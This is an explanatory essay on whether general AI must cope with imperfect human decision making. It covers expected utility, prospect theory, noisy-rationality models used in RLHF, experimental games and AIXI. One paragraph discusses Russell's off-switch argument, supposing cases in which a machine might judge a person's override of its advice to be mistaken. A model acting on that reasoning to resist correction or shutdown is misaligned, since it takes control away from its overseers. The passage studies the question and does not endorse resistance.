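# Whether AGI must learn to cope with the uncertainty and imperfection of human-style decision making

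## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well. Such a machine would work among people, who do not choose the way the textbook theory of rational choice prescribes. They decide in a hurry, take bad gambles and act on moods. Some researchers hold that an AGI must learn to cope with this kind of decision making, and perhaps must make decisions that way itself. Others think a flawless decision maker would manage well enough, because it could learn about people as it learns about the rest of the world.

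Someone who pays $2 every week for a one-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 loses about $52 a year on average, because each ticket pays back an average of $1. An observer could explain this in several ways. The buyer may have no feel for how small one in 1,000 is. Or the buyer may know the odds exactly and find $1 a week a low price for having something to look forward to. Or $1,000 may be the sum that would clear a debt, and so matter to the buyer more than a thousand times as much as $2 does. Each explanation fits the same purchase. A machine that only had to keep the shop stocked with tickets could ignore the difference, but one that managed the buyer's money would have to take it into account.

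### Expected utility and the ideal chooser

Utility is a number that stands for how strongly someone prefers an outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each thing that could happen by its probability, then add up the results:

EU(a) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Option a has possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility as a weighted average. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average.

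The idea of maximising expected utility took nearly three centuries to develop. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it from the theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising average value, through Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it axioms in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out one version of these axioms. A person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not be circular. If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one. A preference between two gambles must also stay the same when both are mixed, at the same odds, with the same third gamble. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility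 function.

The axioms don't specify which outcomes a person should like. Someone who enjoys waiting for the draw can buy a lottery ticket every week and still satisfy all of them, so buying the tickets doesn't by itself prove that a person is irrational.

An idealised optimiser is an expected-utility maximiser with unlimited computation and no errors of reasoning. It may not know some facts, such as which ticket will win, but it knows everything that follows from the facts it has. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with expected-utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

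Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, thought this hopeless as an account of how people decide. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* reported a complete lack of evidence that anyone performs such computations in choices of any complexity. One of its examples was chess, where eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon examined fewer than 100 continuations in each of two such positions by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position and dropping a move once it failed. A house seller does something similar by settling on an acceptable price and taking the first offer above it. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision making within limits of time, information and computation.

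### Learning about people and playing against them

An agent that does not know what someone is like can learn by Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability for each explanation, called a prior, and shifts probability towards the explanations that made the observed behaviour more likely. Suppose a machine starts with two equally likely explanations of the ticket buyer's behaviour. Either the buyer enjoys the draw and buys in nine weeks out of ten, or the buyer acts on a whim and buys in five weeks out of ten. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of enjoyment by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After one ticket the probability of enjoyment is 64%, and after ten in a row it is 99.7%.

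However, updating only moves probability among the explanations the machine started with. If the buyer misjudges small chances but the machine gave that possibility a prior of zero, its probability will stay at zero no matter how many tickets the person buys.

Two more ideas from game theory apply when other people's choices affect the agent's results. Equilibrium play means using a strategy from a set, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means each player picks each move at random a third of the time. A best response is the strategy that does best against what the others actually do. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, the best response is to play paper every round, which on average wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The equilibrium strategy only breaks even against the same opponent,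 but it doesn't require the accurate forecast of the opponent's play that a best response does.

### Noisy rationality

To forecast or interpret people, AI researchers most often use a compromise between the idealised optimiser and the real person. They assume that people usually pick better options and sometimes slip, with small slips more common than big ones. This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from physics:

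P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, and U(a) is the utility of that option (for a gamble, its expected utility). The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Each option's probability is its value of exp(β U(a)) divided by the total for all the options, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that β runs from zero, where choice is completely random, towards infinity, where the person always takes the best option.

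If utility is counted in dollars, skipping the ticket scores 0 and buying it scores −1. At β = 0, the person buys it half the time. The chance falls to 27% at β = 1 and to 0.7% at β = 5. Choice depends on β times the difference in utility, so the value of β depends on the unit, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If utility were counted in cents, β would have to be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour. The paper approximates an optimal planner with β = 10,000, which leaves almost no randomness.

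Suppose the buyer never misses a week. If the weeks are independent, the model at β = 1 gives a full year of purchases a probability of about 2 in 10³⁰. Even at β = 0, where the buyer in effect tosses a coin, the probability is about one in 4.5 quadrillion, so more noise doesn't explain the purchases. A negative β could, but it describes someone who prefers to lose money. Either the buyer gets something from the ticket besides money, or the buyer errs in a predictable direction, which is a bias.

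This matters outside lotteries because companies train chatbots with methods that assume noisy rationality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program uses the comparisons to score how good each answer is. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual method fixes one β for all raters and comparisons. It therefore treats every mistake as random noise, including those that most raters make in the same direction.

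### The main argument

With these terms in place, the case against the idealised optimiser is short.

1. An agent that lives among people must predict them to reach its goals.
2. People depart systematically from expected utility.
3. An idealised optimiser would treat people as if they were idealised optimisers too.
4. So an idealised optimiser would do badly among people.

Premise 1 is a modest assumption. It may not apply to a machine that only checks proofs, but it will apply to one that drives in traffic or bargains over a price. The psychologist Tom Griffiths puts it strongly in *Humans*, saying that it is important for people to have a theory of how machines work and even more important for machines to have a theory of how people work.

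Decades of experiments support premise 2. Horter and colleagues describe a famous one in which people read about Linda, a bright former student activist. Most judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Random mistakes would not favor one wrong answer like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's choices depend on how the options are worded, and that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They say prospect theory, a rival account of choice from psychology, describes these patterns better than expected utility theory does.

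The main problem is with premise 3. How an agent decides is separate from what it assumes about other people, and the formula for expected utility doesn't specify how rational they are. An optimiser can learn that it has met a buyer who misjudges small chances only if its prior includes such buyers. So even for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computation, one has to ask which hypotheses about people it starts with.

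Still, the premise describes a real habit of designers. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled on the podcast AXRP (2020) that the existing techniques for inferring what people want from their behavior all assumed that humans act optimally, which Shah called "clearly false". People may make a similar assumption about each other. Griffiths reports that expected utility is a terrible model of how people act but a good model of how they think *others* will act.

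The conclusion also depends on what "badly" means. In rock-paper-scissors, a player using the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average without knowing anything about the opponent, though it wins less than it could against a predictable one. An agent that has to coordinate with a partner it knows nothing about has no such guarantee.

### Three further claims

People who make this argument often go on to say more, and the additions need arguments of their own.

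One idea behind the claim is that the agent must work out what people want from imperfect choices. Predicting behavior does not require this. A casino can forecast its customers' betting very well without considering whether the betting is good for them, but a machine whose job is to help must consider it. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing blunder, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Griffiths makes the same point about a superintelligent system looking at humanity as a whole. Our failure to cure cancer does not show that we don't want a cure. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats a smaller case, in which an assistant watches simulated users find their way through a maze and estimates how fast their memory fades.

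Another idea is that the agent must know when to defer, letting a person approve, correct or stop what it is about to do. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. In the basic models, it never has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that something is wrong. But that evidence is weaker when the person's judgement is poor. Suppose the machine runs the ticket buyer's budget and the buyer overrides its advice. The machine should give way if the buyer likes the draw, but giving way may do harm if the buyer has misread the odds, and the machine may be unable to tell which case it is in.

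The boldest addition is that the agent must itself decide somewhat as people do. One reason given is that no physical machine has unlimited computation, so every machine needs shortcuts. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) goes further and builds an assistant on human-style rules of thumb, on the grounds that ignoring some information can make decisions both faster and more accurate. Another reason is trust. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people, particularly when the stakes are high, prefer to delegate to an AI that reasons as they would "given sufficient time and information". This argument supports copying a person's considered reasoning, but not hurried decisions such as buying a lottery ticket on impulse.

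Some doubters question whether the idealised optimiser is the right thing to argue about. People once commonly reasoned that a superintelligence would look like an expected-utility maximiser, because any other agent could be exploited. Shah told AXRP that this argument had once helped motivate the work on learning preferences but was no longer persuasive. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out to show that the inference fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. If these critics are right, the main argument could be sound but apply only to a machine that nobody will build.

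Others accept that people are irrational but deny that the machine has to be. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, want machines that do not assume others are perfectly rational, but warn that a machine that imitates human fallibility can seem untrustworthy. On the forum LessWrong, the post *AGI will know* argued that people value nearly everything for emotional reasons, that an AGI would find them impossible to reason with, and that wanting it aligned with their goals might mean wanting it to be irrational too. One reply was that a calculator still adds when the sum serves a silly plan. Another said that the post had confused being bad at getting what one wants with wanting something complicated, and that only the first is irrational. On that view, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake if the buyer misreads the odds, but not if the buyer simply likes waiting for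 the draw.

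## How human choices depart from expected utility

According to Premise 2 of the main argument, people depart systematically from expected utility. If their errors were only random, the noisy-rationality formula would describe their choices well enough, and an agent would need little more than a good estimate of β.

### Noise, bias and limited thinking

Some of the inconsistency in people's choices is random. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money in three sessions, several days apart. They used these choices to estimate the sure sum each student considered as good as each gamble. For the six gambles that came up in more than one session, the correlation between the earlier and later valuations averaged 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match.

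Another of their results shows a bias that noise can't account for. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid a sure $25,000. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most of the managers (68%) took the sure $25,000. When the researchers removed the $25,000 for a rise of less than 30 points from both options, 77% preferred the bet on $75,000. Under the axioms, a payment that both options share should make no difference, yet 53% of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one. Random slips would have made about as many switch the other way, but the percentages imply that only about 8% did.

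People also depart from expected utility because their capacity to reason is limited. In the guessing game, which economists call the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can't lose. If they pick 30 and 50, for example, the average is 40 and the target is about 27, so 30 wins. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at conferences on decision making chose zero. Unusual preferences don't explain this, because anyone who wanted the prize and thought the game through would pick zero. Wrong answers are always too high, so a limit on computation can look just like a bias to an observer.

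### Prospect theory

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes such patterns by changing two parts of the expected-utility calculation. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight, which differs from the probability.

The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, gives the value of gaining or losing x dollars as:

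v(x) = x^α for gains
v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The median student had α = 0.88, so each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25, so a loss counts a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

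The decision weight for a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which makes small probabilities count for more and large ones for less. For a gain, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42%, and a 95% chance as 79%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is the function's value for the chance of winning *at least* that amount, minus its value for the chance of winning more. This cumulative weighting prevents the theory from ever ranking a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

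Together, the two formulas produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The last column of the table covers all the gambles of each type, where "unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less and "likely" means 50% or more.

| Gamble | Average result | Median sure amount that felt equal | Risk-seeking choices for this type |
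|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 | 78% |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 | 10% |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | 20% |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | 87% |

Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. The group was small, and each student received $25 regardless of their choices. But Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of several hundred people in which those who played the gambles for real money gave essentially the same answers as those who didn't.

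### The lottery ticket

The buyer of the $2 ticket has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending up $998 ahead and otherwise loses $2. The calculation below uses the median parameters.

- **Winning:** w(0.001) is about 0.0145 and v(998) is about 436, so the gain contributes about 6.3.
- **Losing:** the weight on a 0.999 chance of loss is about 0.988 and v(−2) is about −4.14, so the loss takes away about 4.1.

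The total is about +2.2, so the buyer takes the ticket and would pay up to about $3.26 for it. The buyer accepts only because the decision weight is larger than the true probability of 0.001. At the true probability, the gain would contribute only 0.4, and a loss-averse buyer would refuse the ticket.

Replacing the average loss of $1 with +2.2 in the noisy-rationality formula shows how much a bias can explain that noise can't. At β = 1, the person buys in about 90% of weeks, and the probability of buying every week for a year is about one in 230. With money alone as the utility, that probability was about 2 in 10³⁰.

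This result is fragile, however, because one in 1,000 is far below the range of probabilities, 0.05 to 0.95, where Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting function fits well. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. The result is also sensitive to γ. If γ is 0.68 instead of 0.61, the gain term drops to about 3.9 and the buyer keeps the $2 instead.

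How the buyer thinks about the purchase also matters. Suppose the shop sold a year's tickets in advance, at $104 for 52 draws. The chance of winning at least once is about 5%. The same formulas and parameters now give a gain term of about 59 and a loss term of about 114, so a person who would buy each ticket separately would refuse to buy them all together. Prospect theory assumes that people frame a decision before they evaluate it, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that nobody has a formal theory of framing. An agent with the right formulas could still make the wrong prediction if it guessed the wrong frame.

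### How emotion enters

None of these formulas includes emotion, but the feelings people expect to have later can affect their choices. Someone who always plays the same lottery number may buy a ticket for fear of missing the week it comes up. This is anticipated regret, in which people compare a result with what another choice would have brought, while in anticipated disappointment they compare it with what the *same* choice could have brought. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because an expected-utility maximiser can treat a bad feeling as part of the outcome.

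The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built regret into a formal theory of choice, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that it doesn't explain what the money managers did. Regret theory compares two options event by event. Both original options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, so neither could cause regret in that event, and removing that payment from both should not have changed anyone's choice.

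People also have feelings when they choose, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the decision. Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos (2023), in *Anger impairs strategic behavior*, tested the effect of such anger with a three-player guessing game in which the target was 70% of the average. If the other two players each guess 50, the best reply is about 30. If they each guess 30, it is about 18, and so on down to zero. Before playing, some of the 171 students in the first experiment spent ten minutes writing about events that had made them angry. The others wrote about their day and their usual evenings.

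In the first round, the angry players' guesses were on average 27.5 away from the best reply, compared with 22.3 for the control group. Over the ten rounds, after adjusting for earlier play, anger added about 1.9 to the distance and cost players about £0.65 a round, in a game with a £10 prize. Anger also raised the estimated share of players who were not reasoning about their opponents at all. That share rose by 9 percentage points, an increase of more than 30%.

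A second experiment, with 180 students, did the same with sadness and found no significant effect. Castagnetti and colleagues conclude that anger impairs strategic thinking but that negative emotions in general do not. The distances from the best reply support this conclusion, but the payoffs support it less clearly. Sad players earned about £0.53 a round less than their control group, close to the figure for anger, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

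The evidence on stress is weaker still. Alekseenko and colleagues report that stressed players choose higher numbers, citing a 2013 experiment by Leder, Häusser and Mojzisch. That experiment had 60 participants, all men. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues report in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (2021) that the difference appeared only in the fourth round, and only after the original researchers dropped six people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, had not risen as expected.

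Veszteg and colleagues ran a larger test with 192 students in Tokyo. About half of them had to give a speech to two stony-faced judges in lab coats and then count down in 17s from a four-digit number, starting again after every mistake. Cortisol rose markedly in 75% of this group, against 9% of the control group, so the tasks did cause stress. The stressed students' guesses averaged 34.2, compared with 37.5 for the control group. If anything, they reasoned slightly further, but the difference was not significant. The test had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small one. It also had only one round, so it can't settle whether stress matters by the fourth round.

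Evidence on how stress affects gambling is mixed. *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* summarises earlier studies in which stressed men took more risks and stressed women took fewer. In the Tokyo experiment, stressed men chose the risky lottery less often on one of three measures, and the other two showed no significant effect. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in men's risk aversion, but its regression shows the opposite. An agent that assumed upset people think less and gamble more would be going well beyond the evidence.

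People seem to have some working knowledge of each other's emotions. Castagnetti and colleagues describe experiments by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas in which participants could anger an opponent. They did so when anger would make the opponent perform worse, but not when it might help the opponent.

People often mispredict their own choices, partly because they have trouble imagining a state they are not in. The economist George Loewenstein called this the "hot-cold empathy gap". Calm people underestimate how much anger, hunger or craving will change what they do, and people in those states underestimate how differently they will see things once the feeling passes. Someone who plays the lottery may sincerely decide on Sunday to give it up, then buy a ticket on Friday. An agent that predicts people's choices by asking about their plans would therefore need to allow for the state they were in when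 they answered.

### The choices13k dataset

For decades, researchers tested theories of risky choice on small sets of problems. Influential papers used a few dozen, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 13,006 problems, now known as choices13k. Each problem is a choice between two gambles. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which used the dataset to test language models, reports that at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Both papers analysed the 9,831 problems that showed all the probabilities and gave feedback.

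A theory can fail such a test just because researchers chose the wrong curve for its utility function. To avoid this, Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to learn the best curves each theory allows, then tested the theories on problems the networks had not seen. Expected utility with a learned utility function correctly predicted which gamble most people would prefer in 81.4% of problems, and prospect theory did so in 82.3%. A network with no theory built in, which could use all the information about both gambles, reached 84.8%.

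Predicting the majority's favourite is a coarse test, because it treats a gamble that 51% of people choose the same as one that 95% choose. Prospect theory's lead of only one percentage point over expected utility on this test is therefore only weak evidence against premise 2, and against Griffiths's description of expected utility as "terrible". Liu and colleagues report that picking the gamble with the higher average payout has a correlation of only 0.48 with what people did. The theories also differ more clearly in accuracy when the test is to predict *how many* people choose each gamble. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) give a mean squared error of 0.0204 for the neural version of prospect theory and 0.0113 for the best model that Peterson and colleagues built. The square roots of these errors give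 typical misses of about 14 and 11 percentage points.

The best model combines the older theories. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion, and two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that inflates small ones. A neural network takes both gambles as input and sets how much weight each function gets. When one gamble is worse than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. It predicted 84.2% of majority choices, almost as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data.

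People act roughly like expected-utility maximisers on some problems and as prospect theory predicts on others. The most important factor is the set of payoffs on offer, including the best and worst outcomes and how widely the payoffs vary. This undermines the assumption, shared by expected utility, prospect theory and the noisy-rationality formula, that an option's value doesn't depend on the alternative. In choices13k, letting the value of one gamble depend on the other produced the largest single improvement in prediction.

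The dataset also weakens the idea that people buy lottery tickets because they overweight small probabilities. Across all the problems, people overweighted small probabilities much less than in the classic studies, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. One of the mixture model's two weighting functions does still show the effect. Whether a buyer overweights a 1 in 1,000 chance may therefore depend on the other options available.

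An agent could learn only a limited amount from these results, because the problems state the odds, involve no other people and leave out mood. The scores above are also for groups, and individuals are harder to predict. When the researchers fitted the models to individual participants, the mixture's lead was much narrower, with a squared error of 0.058 against 0.063 for prospect theory. However, a neural network also predicted people better than the leading theories did when Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 two-player games, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. The leading theories must therefore miss some systematic patterns in people's choices.

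### Are the biases mistakes?

Many psychologists accept these findings but object to calling the departures errors, because expected utility leaves out the effort of thinking. Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder therefore propose a different standard, resource rationality. By this standard, a rational agent uses the method of thinking that best balances good outcomes against the computation required.

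Griffiths applies this to people's habit of overestimating rare and terrible events such as shark attacks. A person who judges an action by imagining a few outcomes, each as often as it really happens, will usually miss a rare disaster. In Griffiths's example of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, a player who imagined outcomes at their true odds would need 38 of them to be 99.9% sure of thinking of the bullet at least once, and few people would want to think for that long. (Griffiths puts the number at about 51, which is right for 99.99%.) With only a few samples, the most stable estimate comes from imagining each outcome in proportion to its probability times the absolute value of its utility. A person who does this will overestimate how likely extreme events are but will rarely overlook one that matters.

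For the lottery ticket, the win scores 0.001 × 998, or about 1, and the loss scores 0.999 × 2, or about 2. A buyer who followed this rule, with utility in dollars, would imagine winning about a third of the time, which could make one chance in 1,000 feel like a real prospect.

Optimism can help for a similar reason. Griffiths describes people who make choices about a 20-year career but can plan only five years ahead. Those who judge the odds correctly will pass up long shots whose rewards come after year five. Those who overrate their chances will fail more often, but they will sometimes be in a position to receive a large reward when it comes.

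The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation even when calculating takes no time or effort. A fielder who runs so that the ball stays at a constant angle will reach it without estimating its speed or the wind. When data are scarce, a rule that ignores most of them also avoids being misled by chance patterns.

Neither argument justifies every poor choice. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat while knowing that it harms them, Griffiths replied that resource rationality was not meant to explain all poor decisions. A method that works well overall can also do badly in particular situations, such as lotteries, which sell chances at vivid, unlikely prizes.

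The dispute matters little to an agent that has to predict people, since the managers will switch and the buyer will buy whatever their choices are called. Resource rationality may even help with prediction, because it suggests that a bias should shrink when people have more time or an easier way to calculate.

The cause of a bias matters especially to an agent that wants to help. Training people out of a bias makes sense if the bias is a defect in their reasoning. If it comes from a good way of using limited thought, Griffiths expects such training to fail and recommends changing people's surroundings instead. Axelrod added that one can give people better tools, such as calculus for working with rates of change. An assistant that managed the ticket buyer's budget could leave the buyer's reasoning alone and show the yearly price, which is $104 for about a 5% chance of winning at least once.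 Under the 1992 parameters, the buyer would turn that down.

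## Ideal agents and agents that assume ideal people

Premise 3 of the main argument, that an idealised optimiser would treat people as idealised optimisers too, does not hold, because an agent can reason perfectly and still expect people to make mistakes. Two games that economists have studied for decades show how much it matters whether an ideal agent assumes that people are ideal too.

### The guessing game

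In the guessing game with numbers from 0 to 100 and a target of two-thirds of the average, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Suppose there were another, and call the highest number in it k. The average can't be more than k, so two-thirds of the average must be less than k. Whoever chose k would then have a better chance of winning with a lower number, so this can't be an equilibrium. If everyone chooses 0, however, the target is 0 and nobody gains by switching. (If players must choose whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

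A player can also arrive at 0 by elimination. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and choosing anything higher is pointless. If everyone realises this, the average can't exceed 66.7 and the target can't exceed 44.4. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and after 12 steps the limit is below 1.

Each step requires another assumption about the other players. Anyone who reasons correctly will stay at or below 66.7. To rule out everything above 44.4, a player must also believe that the others reason correctly. To rule out everything above 29.6, the player must believe that the others believe this about each other. Choosing 0 requires an endless chain of such beliefs, and a flawless reasoner who doubts any of them has a good reason to choose a higher number.

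If a group's numbers average 36, the target is 24. A player who chose 0 misses it by 24 and loses to anyone who chose a number between 0 and 48.

Two agents in this game could both maximise expected utility, never make a mistake and have the same computing power, and differ only in their forecasts. One is certain that all the other players are idealised optimisers who are certain of the same thing, so it chooses 0. The other expects a third of the players to choose 50, a third 33 and a third 22. It forecasts an average of about 35, chooses 23 and comes very close to the target.

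Level-k reasoning, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead, gives the better forecast. Level-0 players don't consider what the others will do, and their choices average 50. Level-1 players give the best response to level 0, which is two-thirds of 50, or about 33. Level-2 players respond to level 1 by choosing about 22. A level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which gets closer to 0 as k rises.

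Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested this idea on 67 people in four groups, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each round. First-round choices averaged 36.7, which put the target at about 24.5. Nobody chose 0. Almost half the players chose numbers near level 1 (30 to 37) or level 2 (20 to 25), and at most 10% went as far as level 3. About a quarter were in the level-2 range, close to the target, and would have beaten a perfect reasoner that assumed everyone else was perfect too.

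Nagel also ran the game with another 48 people and a target of half the average. Their choices clustered around 25 and 12.5, as the theory predicts. A starting point of 50 fitted the results better than one of 100, so people didn't seem to start from 100 and eliminate numbers.

The best number also depends on who is playing. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment with groups of 18 in which students averaged 29 and audiences at conferences on decision making averaged 19. The targets were therefore about 19 and 13. (Language models, in the paper's own tests, played closer to the equilibrium than people did.)

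### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

People don't play this way. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. The average offer was 41.5% of the money, the most common offer was half, and fewer than 4% of proposers offered a tenth or less. Responders refused 16% of offers.

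Schank and Miller also describe how refusals depend on the offer. The rate falls in roughly a straight line, from 100% for an offer of nothing to zero for an offer of half. On that line, the chance that a responder accepts x dollars out of $100 is 2x%, up to $50. The proposer's average earnings are therefore:

E(x) = (100 − x) × 2x/100

| Offer out of $100 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
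|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $1.98 |
| $10 | 20% | $18 |
| $20 | 40% | $32 |
| $30 | 60% | $42 |
| $40 | 80% | $48 |
| $50 | 100% | $50 |

The proposer's earnings rise as the offer increases to $50, and offering more only gives money away. So a purely selfish proposer should offer half, which earns about 25 times as much as offering $1.

The straight line is a simplification, but it fits the other figures fairly well. It implies that responders would refuse a 41.5% offer about 17% of the time, close to the overall refusal rate of 16%. It also implies that they would refuse a 20% offer 60% of the time, and *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* reports that people refuse offers of 20% or less more than half the time.

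However, earnings change so little between $40 and $50 that a small change in the curve can move the best offer. 1cademy's *Figure 4.17* summarises a textbook chart that compares Kenyan farmers with US students. Among the farmers, 89% accepted an offer of 40% and everyone accepted half. Offering $40 out of $100 would therefore earn a proposer $53.40 on average, slightly more than the $50 from offering half. Only 2% of the farmers accepted a 10% offer, but 58% of the students did, so a $10 offer would earn $1.80 on average from the farmers and $52.20 from the students.

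The proposers seem to have had some sense of this. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, half the farmers offered 40%, while the students' most common offer was 30%.

An agent can estimate such a curve from experience. *Appendix* (2004), from the book *Foundations of Human Sociality*, describes a method that fits an S-shaped curve to the offers and refusals in an experiment, repeats this on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and finds the offer with the highest expected utility for each curve. This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, based on people's actual responses rather than an assumption about how they ought to respond.

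Refusing money isn't necessarily irrational. The prediction that a responder will take $1 assumes that the responder reasons well *and* cares only about money. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting split can maximise expected utility by refusing $1. So an agent that misjudged what the responder wanted could make the wrong offer even to an idealised optimiser.

Proposers can make generous offers out of self-interest. In *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Zamir (2000) argues that both proposers and responders act with clear self-interest. The table supports this for proposers, since the average offer of 41.5% would earn almost as much as the most profitable offer.

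### AIXI as an ideal learner

In both games, a flawless agent does well if it can predict well what people will do. The strongest argument that an ideal agent needs no special model of humans is that it could learn to predict them the same way it learns everything else. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, makes this idea precise.

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and combines their predictions:

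ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e | a)

In this formula, ν is one possible environment, and ν(e | a) is the probability it gives to the observations and rewards e if the agent takes the actions a. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all the environments, and each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so AIXI starts out favouring simple explanations. Its policy π, a rule for what to do after any history, is the one with the highest expected total reward under this mixture:

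AIXI = the π that maximises E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, and the discount factors γ set how much each step counts. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, so rewards are not essential to the idea.

People are part of AIXI's environment, and AIXI gives a nonzero prior to every explanation of that environment that a program can express. If a program can simulate how people choose, with all their biases and moods, it is among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. These hypotheses include level-k reasoning and prospect theory, which are both easy to program.

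Suppose that describing people with realistic biases takes 40 bits more than describing them as idealised optimisers. The realistic hypothesis then starts out about a trillion times less likely. Its odds double each time someone makes a choice to which it gave twice the probability that the idealised hypothesis did. After 40 such choices the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after 50 the realistic one is about 1,000 times more likely. Learning is sometimes much faster. A hypothesis that predicts with certainty that everyone will choose 0 in the guessing game is ruled out the first time someone chooses 33.

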